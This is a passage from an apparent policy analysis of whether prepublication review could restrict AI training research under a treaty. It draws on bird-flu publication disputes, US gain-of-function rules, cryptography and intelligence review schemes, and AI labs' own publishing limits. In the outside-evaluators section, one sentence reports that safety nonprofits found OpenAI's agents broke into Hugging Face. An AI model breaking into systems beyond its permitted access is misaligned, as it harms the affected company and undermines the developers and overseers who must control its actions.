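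This asymmetry is a problem for the treaty as well as for the scientists. An American researcher could win an injunction and publish while her Chinese counterpart stayed silent, and China could fairly complain that the United States was not meeting its obligations. The United States usually handles such conflicts with a reservation, a statement at ratification that it does not accept part of a treaty. It made one in 1992 to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose ban on war propaganda conflicted with the First Amendment. A similar reservation to Article VIII would exempt published papers, the main way a new training method reaches people outside the laboratory that found it.

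## How does review of dangerous biology work, and is it mandatory?

Biologists were arguing over whether to publish dangerous results well before anyone proposed restricting AI research. The best-known dispute began in September 2011, when a Dutch virologist announced that he had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Such work is called dual-use research: it has legitimate purposes, but its results could also help someone cause serious harm. American scientists who take federal money for it must accept review, mostly before the research starts. No American biosecurity policy requires them to get government approval before they publish. The Dutch government once required one team to get such approval, under a law meant for weapons exports.

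### The bird-flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it directly from birds. Virologists wanted to know whether it could ever spread between people as ordinary flu does. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the animals whose flu most resembles human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison got a similar result with a hybrid virus. Both studies showed that a few genetic changes could be enough. The findings could help health officials watch wild strains for warning signs or help someone start a pandemic.

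The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, and the editors asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel with up to 25 voting experts. In December 2011 the board recommended unanimously that neither paper appear in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board wanted the authors to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, because it thought the security risks outweighed the benefits to medicine. Approved researchers would still get the full versions. The board's recommendation was only advice, which the government could ask the authors and journals to follow but could not enforce. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding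 the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them.

The plan failed within four months. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work, at first for 60 days and in the end for about a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization produced a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for both papers to be published in full. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which explained more about how transmissible the viruses were. At the end of March the board reversed itself. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's paper and unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's, according to *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

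The board had concluded that the viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed. But one of its members, the geneticist Ken Berns, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). Nobody had a good way to send the missing details to the people abroad who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The most serious attempt to censor biology papers since the anthrax attacks of 2001 delayed these two by several months and removed nothing from them.

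### The Dutch export licence

On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier would also need an export licence to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). European export rules cover knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, as well as goods. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper outright but had no law that allowed it. Slides from a Dutch presentation, hosted online by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), describe the export licence as the only instrument the government thought it had.

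Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, which could have brought him six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April, a few weeks after the American board had changed its mind. Fouchier said it would have been "strange" to refuse it at that point.

Erasmus went to court anyway to settle the principle. The European rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that his work was basic, though on other occasions he described it as a way to find vaccines. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, it interpreted the exemption strictly and held that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic. In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural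 grounds, because Erasmus already had its licence and had nothing to gain from the case, so the lower court should never have heard it. No court has settled whether the work was basic research or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence.

Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, discussed the consequences in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015). The common opinion, he said, was that researchers still had to ask for a licence. Anyone who wanted to contest the requirement would have to sue before asking for one, or after a refusal. Neither option suits a scientist whose paper will be out of date in a year, since a lawsuit can take several. A licensing rule can therefore stay in force for a long time without any judge deciding whether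 it is lawful. The American *Freedman* conditions are meant to prevent that by requiring the censor to go to court quickly.

The scope of the Dutch rule is also unclear. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist who publishes in a Dutch journal formally exports nothing, although readers on other continents may have the article within minutes. Conference talks and emails raise the same problem. Fouchier stopped discussing the sensitive details in public, but he had presented his first results in Malta months before any official asked for a licence.

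Van der Bruggen and his colleagues at the academy recommended a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onward. The Dutch government rejected the proposal in October 2014, reasoning that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices are part of the government.

### American rules from 2012 to 2025

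In March 2012, in the same week that the advisory board reversed itself, the United States also shifted its focus from reviewing papers before publication to reviewing research before funding it. The idea predated the H5N1 affair. A 2003 report from the US National Academies had listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible, and had proposed reviewing them before the work began.

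The 2012 policy required federal agencies to search the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions oversight duties too, including having a committee review such work. Under White House guidance added in 2017, a government department had to review experiments likely to produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before funding them. A 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, combined these systems and sorted research into two categories, with stricter review for the one covering pandemic pathogens.

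*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day meeting in October 2024 of 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply the 2024 policy. The participants supported the policy's aims but found its language so vague that two universities could read the same sentence and reach opposite conclusions. Some said they "literally don't know how to apply this". They also complained about the cost of unfunded paperwork. Like its predecessors, the policy covered only federally funded research, and participants feared that risky work would move to places with less oversight.

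They never had to apply the 2024 policy, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace it and stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is routine, but in politics the term usually means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Two days later NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for applying the 2024 policy and announced that the agency would refuse new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June NIH ended its support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with weak oversight, and suspended support for the rest. Scientists had less than two weeks to report any work that met the new definition, according to the Washington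 Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They took more than a year.

### The 2026 policy, step by step

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces all four earlier policies and drops their reliance on lists of pathogens. Research on any biological agent now counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. The federal government will not fund such research. "Potential" gain-of-function research, which might lead to one of those outcomes, can still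 receive federal funding after review. Separate rules prohibit or restrict funding for research abroad, depending on the country and the people involved.

A virologist at a state university who wants NIH money to study how a flu virus becomes resistant to a drug must decide, before she applies, whether her project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. A university official must certify, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful. If she thinks the project might qualify, she takes it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to judge it and no stake in the outcome. She and the committee must write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she submits the proposal.

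If NIH is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must show how she will avoid doing the prohibited research, for example by replacing the flu virus with a harmless relative. Proposing to do the same research in a safer building is not enough. The plan also covers safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who may enter the laboratory.

The proposal next goes to a single review body for the whole federal government, called the independent third-party review body. The name overstates its independence, because the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials, though members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies can share information with it. The body sends a recommendation to NIH, which makes the decision. The recommendation should come within 90 days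 "to the extent practicable", so the researcher cannot insist on that deadline. An expedited review, for emergencies and national security, should take no more than 30 days.

If she gets the grant, she must follow the plan as a condition of it, and her university's committee checks at least once a year that she does. If unexpected results mean the work may now count as dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours.

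Most applicants will attest that their research is not covered, and the federal review body will assess those projects only if it audits them. It may audit up to 25% of these attestations each year, chosen at random. Even at that maximum, a false attestation would have a one-in-four chance of being audited. Someone who filed five would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of at least one audit, assuming the selections are independent. An audit would catch a false attestation only if the auditors recognised the problem.

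Heavy penalties make up for some of that. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. So can a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work that she did not anticipate. Agencies may treat a researcher's violation as her employer's, which gives universities a strong reason to police their staff. The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from people who cheat it. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), a law-firm briefing, warns institutions about this liability risk.

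Review is mandatory in practice for university laboratories. Institutions that receive any federal life-sciences money must evaluate all their life-sciences research, including projects funded by foundations or companies, and report the risky ones every year. Under the policy, private companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the same procedures, though neglecting them could hurt their chances of getting federal money later. Officials acknowledge in a footnote that only new legislation could stop everyone from doing risky research, and they have asked a working group to look into privately funded research. Private laboratories that handle listed pathogens must still follow separate federal rules, including rules on who may work with those pathogens.

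The policy puts pressure on researchers through their grants, which works because few academic virologists can do without one. Companies do much of the algorithmic research in AI with their own money, so a policy modelled on this one would not affect them.

### What happens to the manuscript

Gain-of-function rules do not require officials to approve biology papers before publication. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, authors must also describe the precautions they took and say whether their university committee reviewed the work. Journals "should consider" setting up their own review procedures, and editors "could consider" giving such manuscripts extra scrutiny, but neither step is mandatory.

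Two provisions come closer to control over publication. A risk mitigation plan can include disclosure to journals before researchers submit a manuscript, along with other ways of managing information, and these terms bind the researcher once the agency makes them a condition of the grant. An agency could conceivably use such a plan to require a delay or the removal of a method, but the agency might then face the objection that succeeded against the contract condition in *Stanford v. Sullivan*. The second provision requires institutions to "avoid public release of information compromising national security". The policy does not create a procedure for submitting a paper or name an official to decide what compromises security, so a cautious university lawyer might hold back more than the government would have asked for.

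For now, the policy leaves purely computational research largely unrestricted. The ban doesn't cover building software that designs new biological agents, or even using it to design one, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet.

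Agency guidance could change some of this. NIH's notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gives agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish their guidance. One passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance. No agency had published its guidance by early October 2026, and the research that NIH had flagged in 2025 was still on hold. A draft NIH biosafety policy, open for comment until 19 October, is separate and covers laboratory safety. Agency guidance under the stopping policy could make disclosure to journals a standard term of every reviewed grant. Agencies would find it harder to turn "should consider" into a duty for journals, because journals do not receive the grants.

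### What the reviews have caught

Journals have reviewed manuscripts for security risks since 2003, when 32 editors, most of them from American journals, agreed on voluntary guidelines. An editor who thinks a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits may ask for changes or reject it. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures from journals and funders up to early 2014 and was struck by how little they had found. The table gives his numbers.

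| Reviewer | Period | Flagged for security | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After the 2003 guidelines | 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts | Extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005 to 2008 | 28 of 74,000 biology submissions | No rejections on security grounds |
| Wellcome Trust, a British research funder | To the end of 2006 | 3 proposals | No overall concern |
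| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | 2 proposals | Both turned down on scientific merit |

The microbiology journals flagged about one manuscript in 5,300 and the Nature group about one in 2,600. The Danish biosecurity centre, which licenses some research with direct weapons potential, told Rappert that it had found no publications of concern. In 2005, journals published the papers describing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus after deciding that the benefits outweighed the risks. The H5N1 papers, often cited as the exception, were published in full.

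These figures could mean that very little biology is dangerous enough to hold back, or that the reviewers missed most of the work that was. Rappert leans towards the second explanation, because the US government spent billions of dollars on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on the kind of work that should raise concern, and the number of flagged cases barely moved. The system also depended on scientists to spot problems in their own research, and many organisations, including the World Medical Association and the Royal Society, thought that scientists knew too little about how others might misuse it.

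U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* is based on documents that the advocacy group obtained through a lawsuit. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research, called them "depressing" and argued that they show why past policies failed. An advocacy group has an interest in the worst reading of such emails, and an objection inside a committee does not prove that the committee decided wrongly. But the episode points to a weakness in funding review: the agency that wants the research also judges its risks. The new single review body is meant to help with that, though an agency can still decide against its recommendation.

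Neither side can prove its case from the number of flagged projects, because it doesn't measure how many the system misses. Estimating that requires rechecking a random sample of projects that scientists declared harmless. The 2026 audits could do this on a large scale for the first time. If auditors examined 2,000 such declarations and found two false ones, officials could estimate that about one in a thousand was wrong. The review body has to publish an annual report on its recommendations, but the policy does not require it to publish the audit findings, which would be more useful.

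### Are the new definitions too broad?

Microbiologists worry that the government has overcorrected. ASM, whose journals had flagged three manuscripts, responded that the policy's definitions are broad, its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and its penalties are high (ASM 2026). It supports strong oversight but expects the policy to shut down research that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research "to detect, prevent, and treat illness."

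The definitions support the complaint about ambiguity. The ban applies to research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while review applies to research with the potential for one, which the policy explains as a "non-trivial likelihood". Nobody has said where non-trivial ends and substantial begins, yet that line decides whether a project is reviewed or banned. One listed outcome is a change in the range of species that an agent can infect. Virologists routinely cause such a change when they adapt human viruses to mice to test drugs. This counts only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and two sensible committees might well disagree about that.

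A researcher who guesses wrong risks five years without federal money, so she has good reason to drop a borderline project or never propose it. Counts of rejected applications will not capture this chilling effect. The worry from the 2024 workshop, that universities would interpret the same words differently, is more serious now because the new policy covers every biological agent and carries heavier consequences.

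Supporters value the policy's breadth. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against such work. He writes that the policy rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also likes the case-by-case review of unclear projects, since no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. He is right about lists, because a scientist could avoid the 2012 policy by working on a pathogen outside its list of fifteen. But scientists could tell in advance from the old lists which work would be reviewed, which is mostly not possible with the new definitions.

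The RAND working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) proposes a way to keep the broad scope and regain some of that certainty. RAND, an American policy research institute, urges agencies to adopt open, objective criteria for identifying dangerous gain-of-function research, which expert reviewers or AI systems could then apply to each proposal. Agencies could still include such criteria in the guidance due in November. Otherwise each university committee will have to write its own criteria, and its researchers will face the penalty if federal auditors disagree.

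## Would prepublication review work for AI papers?

American oversight of biology research happens mostly before the research starts, so it offers little guidance on how officials would vet finished papers. Two other American schemes are closer precedents. In the 1980s, academic cryptographers voluntarily sent their manuscripts to an intelligence agency, and former intelligence officers must still get theirs cleared before publication.

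### The cryptographers' voluntary scheme

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, scheduled a symposium that included papers on powerful new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer then wrote to the society, warning that the talks might break an arms-export law. He gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the symposium went ahead and the government took no action. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director denied trying to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

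The NSA also had some influence over grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent it cryptography proposals for comment, but refused to accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA encryption, and suggested that they talk to the agency about funding instead. The NSF funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any result that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

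That year the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. It also had not sought security clearances for its members, so it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

Under the group's plan, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency was to return each one promptly and, "to the extent feasible", explain any cuts, changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors did not have to take part or comply. The group's one dissenter was George Davida, a computer scientist who had briefly been under a secrecy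 order for an encryption device he invented. He warned that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two of them. It settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other fields, because cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA's reviewer also used cryptography every day and could tell which results mattered. The NSA itself disliked reviewing manuscripts that journals were already circulating, and it feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through as private companies drew more people into the field.

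A 1989 case bore out the first worry. Xerox, a large government contractor, sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox complied. But an outside reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties activist, who posted it to an internet discussion group. The paper appeared at the field's main conference the following year.

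The scheme faded as the field grew, probably because authors could ignore it without penalty. The government also had export rules, which did carry penalties. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes officials applying them to academic talks inside the United States, on the theory that a foreigner in the audience might take the information home. Bernstein's lawsuit challenged those rules.

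### Former intelligence officers

Frank Snepp, who had served with the CIA in Vietnam, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency, although he had signed an agreement to do so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that he had to hand over everything he had earned from it. It reasoned that the CIA cannot do its job if former officers decide for themselves what is safe to print.

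Several agencies now run such systems, and in 2019 five former officials challenged them in *Edgar v. Haines*. According to Justia's *U.S. 4th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, they argued that the rules gave authors no fair notice of what to submit, gave officials sweeping discretion and lacked the safeguards that courts require of censors. The Fourth Circuit held in 2021 that the systems were "reasonable". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to *Edgar v. Haines* (2020, later updated), a page by the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group.

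Delays are common. The NSA's *Prepublication Review* page allows up to 30 business days for a review and warns that the time varies with the workload. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, which submits its magazine articles for review, tells its members to expect 30 to 90 days or more. Mark Fallon, a plaintiff in *Edgar*, waited more than seven months for clearance of a book about the abuse of prisoners at Guantánamo, and the reviewers cut it in 113 places.

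The plaintiffs also alleged that well-connected authors got faster and kinder reviews. The case of John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, suggests that authors can also get worse treatment. In April 2020 the career official who reviewed his critical memoir concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then ordered a second review by a political appointee, who concluded that it still contained a lot. The government asked for an order blocking the book that would also have covered his publisher and booksellers. A judge refused in June because copies had already shipped across the country.

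The Snepp model of prepublication review works in law because the people it covers agreed to review in return for access to secrets, but a graduate student who finds a better optimiser has made no such agreement.

### *Stanford v. Sullivan*

A government could instead try to get researchers to agree to review as a condition of funding. In 1989 the National Institutes of Health offered contracts of about $1.5 million each for research on an artificial heart. A clause required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the officer then had 60 days to decide. Stanford refused the clause, so the agency gave the contract to St. Louis University, which apparently accepted it.

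Stanford sued and won. In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Greene called the clause a prior restraint. The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, decided a few months earlier, in which the Supreme Court had let it forbid staff at federally funded family-planning clinics to discuss abortion. Greene distinguished *Rust* on two grounds. First, the clinic staff could still say what they liked outside the funded project, whereas the Stanford team could not discuss its findings even on its own time and with its own money. Second, the Court in *Rust* had said that vague conditions on speech are invalid at universities, and Greene thought this clause was very vague because it let the officer block findings that "could create erroneous conclusions". He asked who would decide that a conclusion was erroneous, and whether it would be an official with no scientific training.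 To be sure of complying, a careful university would have to publish only what the officer had approved. Greene ordered the agency to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

The government also conceded that it could not impose such a restraint on scientists it did not fund. The ruling came from one district judge and binds no other court. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, an article about the bird-flu dispute, calls such grant conditions only "arguably unconstitutional". According to the article, the government's power to restrict publication is clear only when it has properly classified the research.

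The ruling did not end the practice. COGR's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a survey by an association of research universities, found that agencies were still writing restrictive clauses into awards and that the Defense Department was the largest source. Universities can refuse these clauses, and Stanford's *Openness in Research* policy forbids contracts that limit its freedom to disclose results, with some exceptions. Richer universities can turn the money down more easily, so review by contract would restrict poorer ones most.

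### How AI laboratories review their own papers

AI companies already decide what their researchers may publish, and no constitutional rule stops them. The first well-known case was GPT-2, a text generator. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer-science graduates of Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had held back the weights, the training code and the data but published a paper explaining the approach. A research ban would need to do roughly the reverse and hold back the explanation, because that is what lets other people make progress.

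Companies have since become more careful about what they explain. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023), Anthropic said it generally does not publish research that makes AI systems more capable, including work that makes language models more efficient, because it does not want to speed up AI progress. This is close to a voluntary version of Article VIII's rule on publishing, although Anthropic still uses the methods itself.

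Google DeepMind seems to restrict publication for commercial reasons. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. Researchers told the newspaper that the company had also held back work showing its own models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The head of a Norwegian AI company complained in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025) that a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be hard to release under the new rules.

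Later that year Meta added a review step for its Fundamental AI Research lab. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reports that Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, was upset enough to talk about resigning as its chief scientist. Heise's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing.

At OpenAI the complaints concern economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a Wired report that the company had grown wary of publishing findings about jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this reluctance. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that his team had more or less become the company's advocacy arm.

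In 2026 the argument turned to outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that until early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what visiting safety evaluators could publish, weeks after both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information. It had done so in a report by two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, on how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The nonprofits stood by their findings but admitted that they had written the report partly to avoid discouraging developers from allowing future investigations.

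If the reports from DeepMind and OpenAI are accurate, rules meant to guard valuable secrets came to cover embarrassing results as well. A government reviewer would be similarly tempted to block any paper that exposed a flaw in a system the government had bought.

### A compulsory scheme, tested

Suppose Congress wrote the most careful scheme it could. Before showing anyone outside their institution a method for training general-purpose models, authors would declare whether it saves computation, how much, and at what scale they tested it. They could immediately share any method that saves less than a third. A reviewer would have 30 days to examine the rest and could object only on evidence that the saving would be at least twofold at 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's higher threshold. To block the paper for longer, the agency would have to go to a judge within two weeks and bear the burden of proof,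 as *Freedman* requires.

Thirty days would be quick by the standards of existing schemes.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| NSF cryptography grant, 1980 | Adleman, as grant holder | 60 days |
| NIH heart contract, 1989 | University researchers under contract | 45 days' notice, plus 60 days to decide a claim |
| NSA review, current | People with past or present NSA ties | 30 business days, often longer |
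| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its own staff | Six months for certain papers |

Ten papers that each save 10% of the computation would all fall below the trigger for review, but together they would give a 2.9-fold saving (1 / 0.9¹⁰), almost a full year's progress at the usual threefold rate. If Congress lowered the trigger to catch them, much of the field would need review. The twofold test for refusal is also hard to apply. Savings measured on small models can vanish at larger scale or grow, as the transformer's did, so a reviewer who saw only small experiments would have to guess the saving at scale.

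Deciding who must submit is just as awkward. In December 2024 Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, described an optimiser called Muon in a blog post. He and others had developed it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two months later Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, reported that a refined version needed about half the computation of the standard optimiser. Because Jordan published without going through a journal or conference, a rule aimed at publishers would have missed him. The duty to submit would therefore have to fall on individuals, including hobbyists who may never have heard of it.

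Most machine-learning researchers post a preprint on a public server without waiting for peer review. A government could require American servers to reject any training paper that lacks a clearance number. An author could still upload the paper to a server abroad in five minutes, though doing so would be a crime. Authors waiting for clearance could also lose credit if a rival posts the same idea first. The reviewing agency could reduce this risk by certifying the date it received each manuscript, so that an author could later prove priority.

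Code is harder to review than papers. Programmers working together on a public repository may change it many times a day. If every change needed clearance, shared projects would stop. If only the first version needed clearance, an author could get a harmless version cleared and add the new method later.

Foreign co-authors make it unclear when publication begins, since a draft emailed to a colleague in Toronto has already left the country. The government has shown that it will restrict access by nationality. When it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two models, the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, according to Sherwood News. A similar rule for manuscripts would stop many American research groups from sharing drafts with some of their own members. Without such a rule, the co-author in Toronto could publish the paper without review. Under a treaty,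 a paper with authors in three member states might need approval from all three, and the strictest reviewer would then decide whether it could be published.

A judge would have to hear an appeal in private, since an open hearing would publish the method. The agency would bring experts who had seen hundreds of other blocked papers, while the author would need the agency's permission to show her manuscript to a colleague she wanted to call as a witness. The cryptographers' panel, with a majority from outside the NSA, is a better model for the first stage of an appeal. Members of a similar panel for AI would need clearances, though, so the government would still have a say in who could serve.

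### How many reviewers?

The staff needed for a first reading is

*reviewers* = *N* × *h* / *H*,

where *N* is the number of papers a year, *h* the hours spent on each and *H* the hours a reviewer works in a year. With 100,000 papers, two hours each and 1,600 working hours, the answer is 125 full-time experts. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted more than 242,000 AI publications worldwide in 2023, which would need about 303.

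A reviewer can notice a suspicious paper in two hours but needs longer to judge it. If reviewers found problems as often as the NSA did, in two of every 46 papers, and spent a working week on each of those papers, the numbers would rise as follows.

| Papers a year | Reviewers for first reading | Papers needing a close reading | Reviewers for close reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,575 (submissions to NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2025) | 27 | 938 | 23 |
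| 100,000 | 125 | 4,348 | 109 |
| 242,000 (AI Index, 2023) | 303 | 10,522 | 263 |

The largest total, 566 people, would cost a rich government very little, but finding them would be harder than paying them. That total equals about 11% of the roughly 5,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues count at the top AI companies, and few of those researchers would give up their salaries to review manuscripts. The rate of problem papers is also a guess. At the rate the American microbiology journals reported, about one in 5,300, reviewers would closely read 45 of the 242,000 papers instead of 10,522.

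The true workload could be lower, because most AI papers apply existing methods and a declaration would exempt them from review. It could also be higher, because the AI Index does not count repositories and blog posts like Jordan's, and somebody would have to check a sample of the declarations. AI systems could do much of the first reading, as RAND has suggested for biology proposals. But a system that can reliably tell which training ideas will work at scale would itself be very useful for the research the treaty restricts.

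Prepublication review would also let reviewers see, and possibly steal, every valuable unpublished idea. Companies negotiating with evaluators have already considered a smaller version of this risk. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The risk would be greater with a national review office, which would hold the best ideas of all the laboratories in one archive.

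### Safety research that improves capability

Reviewers could not simply approve safety papers and scrutinize only capability papers, because some safety research also makes models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards the answers they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters to follow instructions, and reported that people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

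Anthropic sorts its research into three kinds. Capability research makes models better at tasks in general. Alignment capabilities research develops new training methods, such as RLHF, that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science studies whether a model really is aligned. People concerned with AI safety still disagree about whether RLHF was safety research at all. Anthropic says it was, because later safety methods build on it. Both sides could be right, but a reviewer would still have to approve or block a paper on RLHF.

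Safety and capabilities research overlap because a model that reliably does what people ask is more useful, and training it to do so often means finding a better source of feedback. Anthropic expects that AI systems will eventually have to help supervise other AIs, since people cannot check everything a very capable model does. A method for producing good feedback without human labour would make training safer and cheaper. Such a method could easily count as Restricted Research under the MIRI draft, which lists data generation among its frontier methods.

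Research that only analyzes existing models can help others build new ones. Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism inside small language models that helps the models continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In 2022 a Stanford group used tests based on that work to design H3, a new kind of language model intended to process long texts with less computation. A reviewer of the original study would have had no good reason to block it.

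Cutting the dangerous details, as the biosecurity board proposed for the bird-flu papers, would not help much here. A laboratory that wants to use a new version of RLHF to make its models safer needs the recipe, and the same recipe makes the models more capable. Blocking such papers could even lengthen the halt, because its end depends partly on progress in alignment research. Approving all of them would encourage authors to present capabilities research as safety research. Reviewers would also tend to reject close cases, because they are more likely to get into trouble for approving a paper that helps build a dangerous model than for blocking a useful one that nobody ever sees.

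### What review could achieve, and for whom

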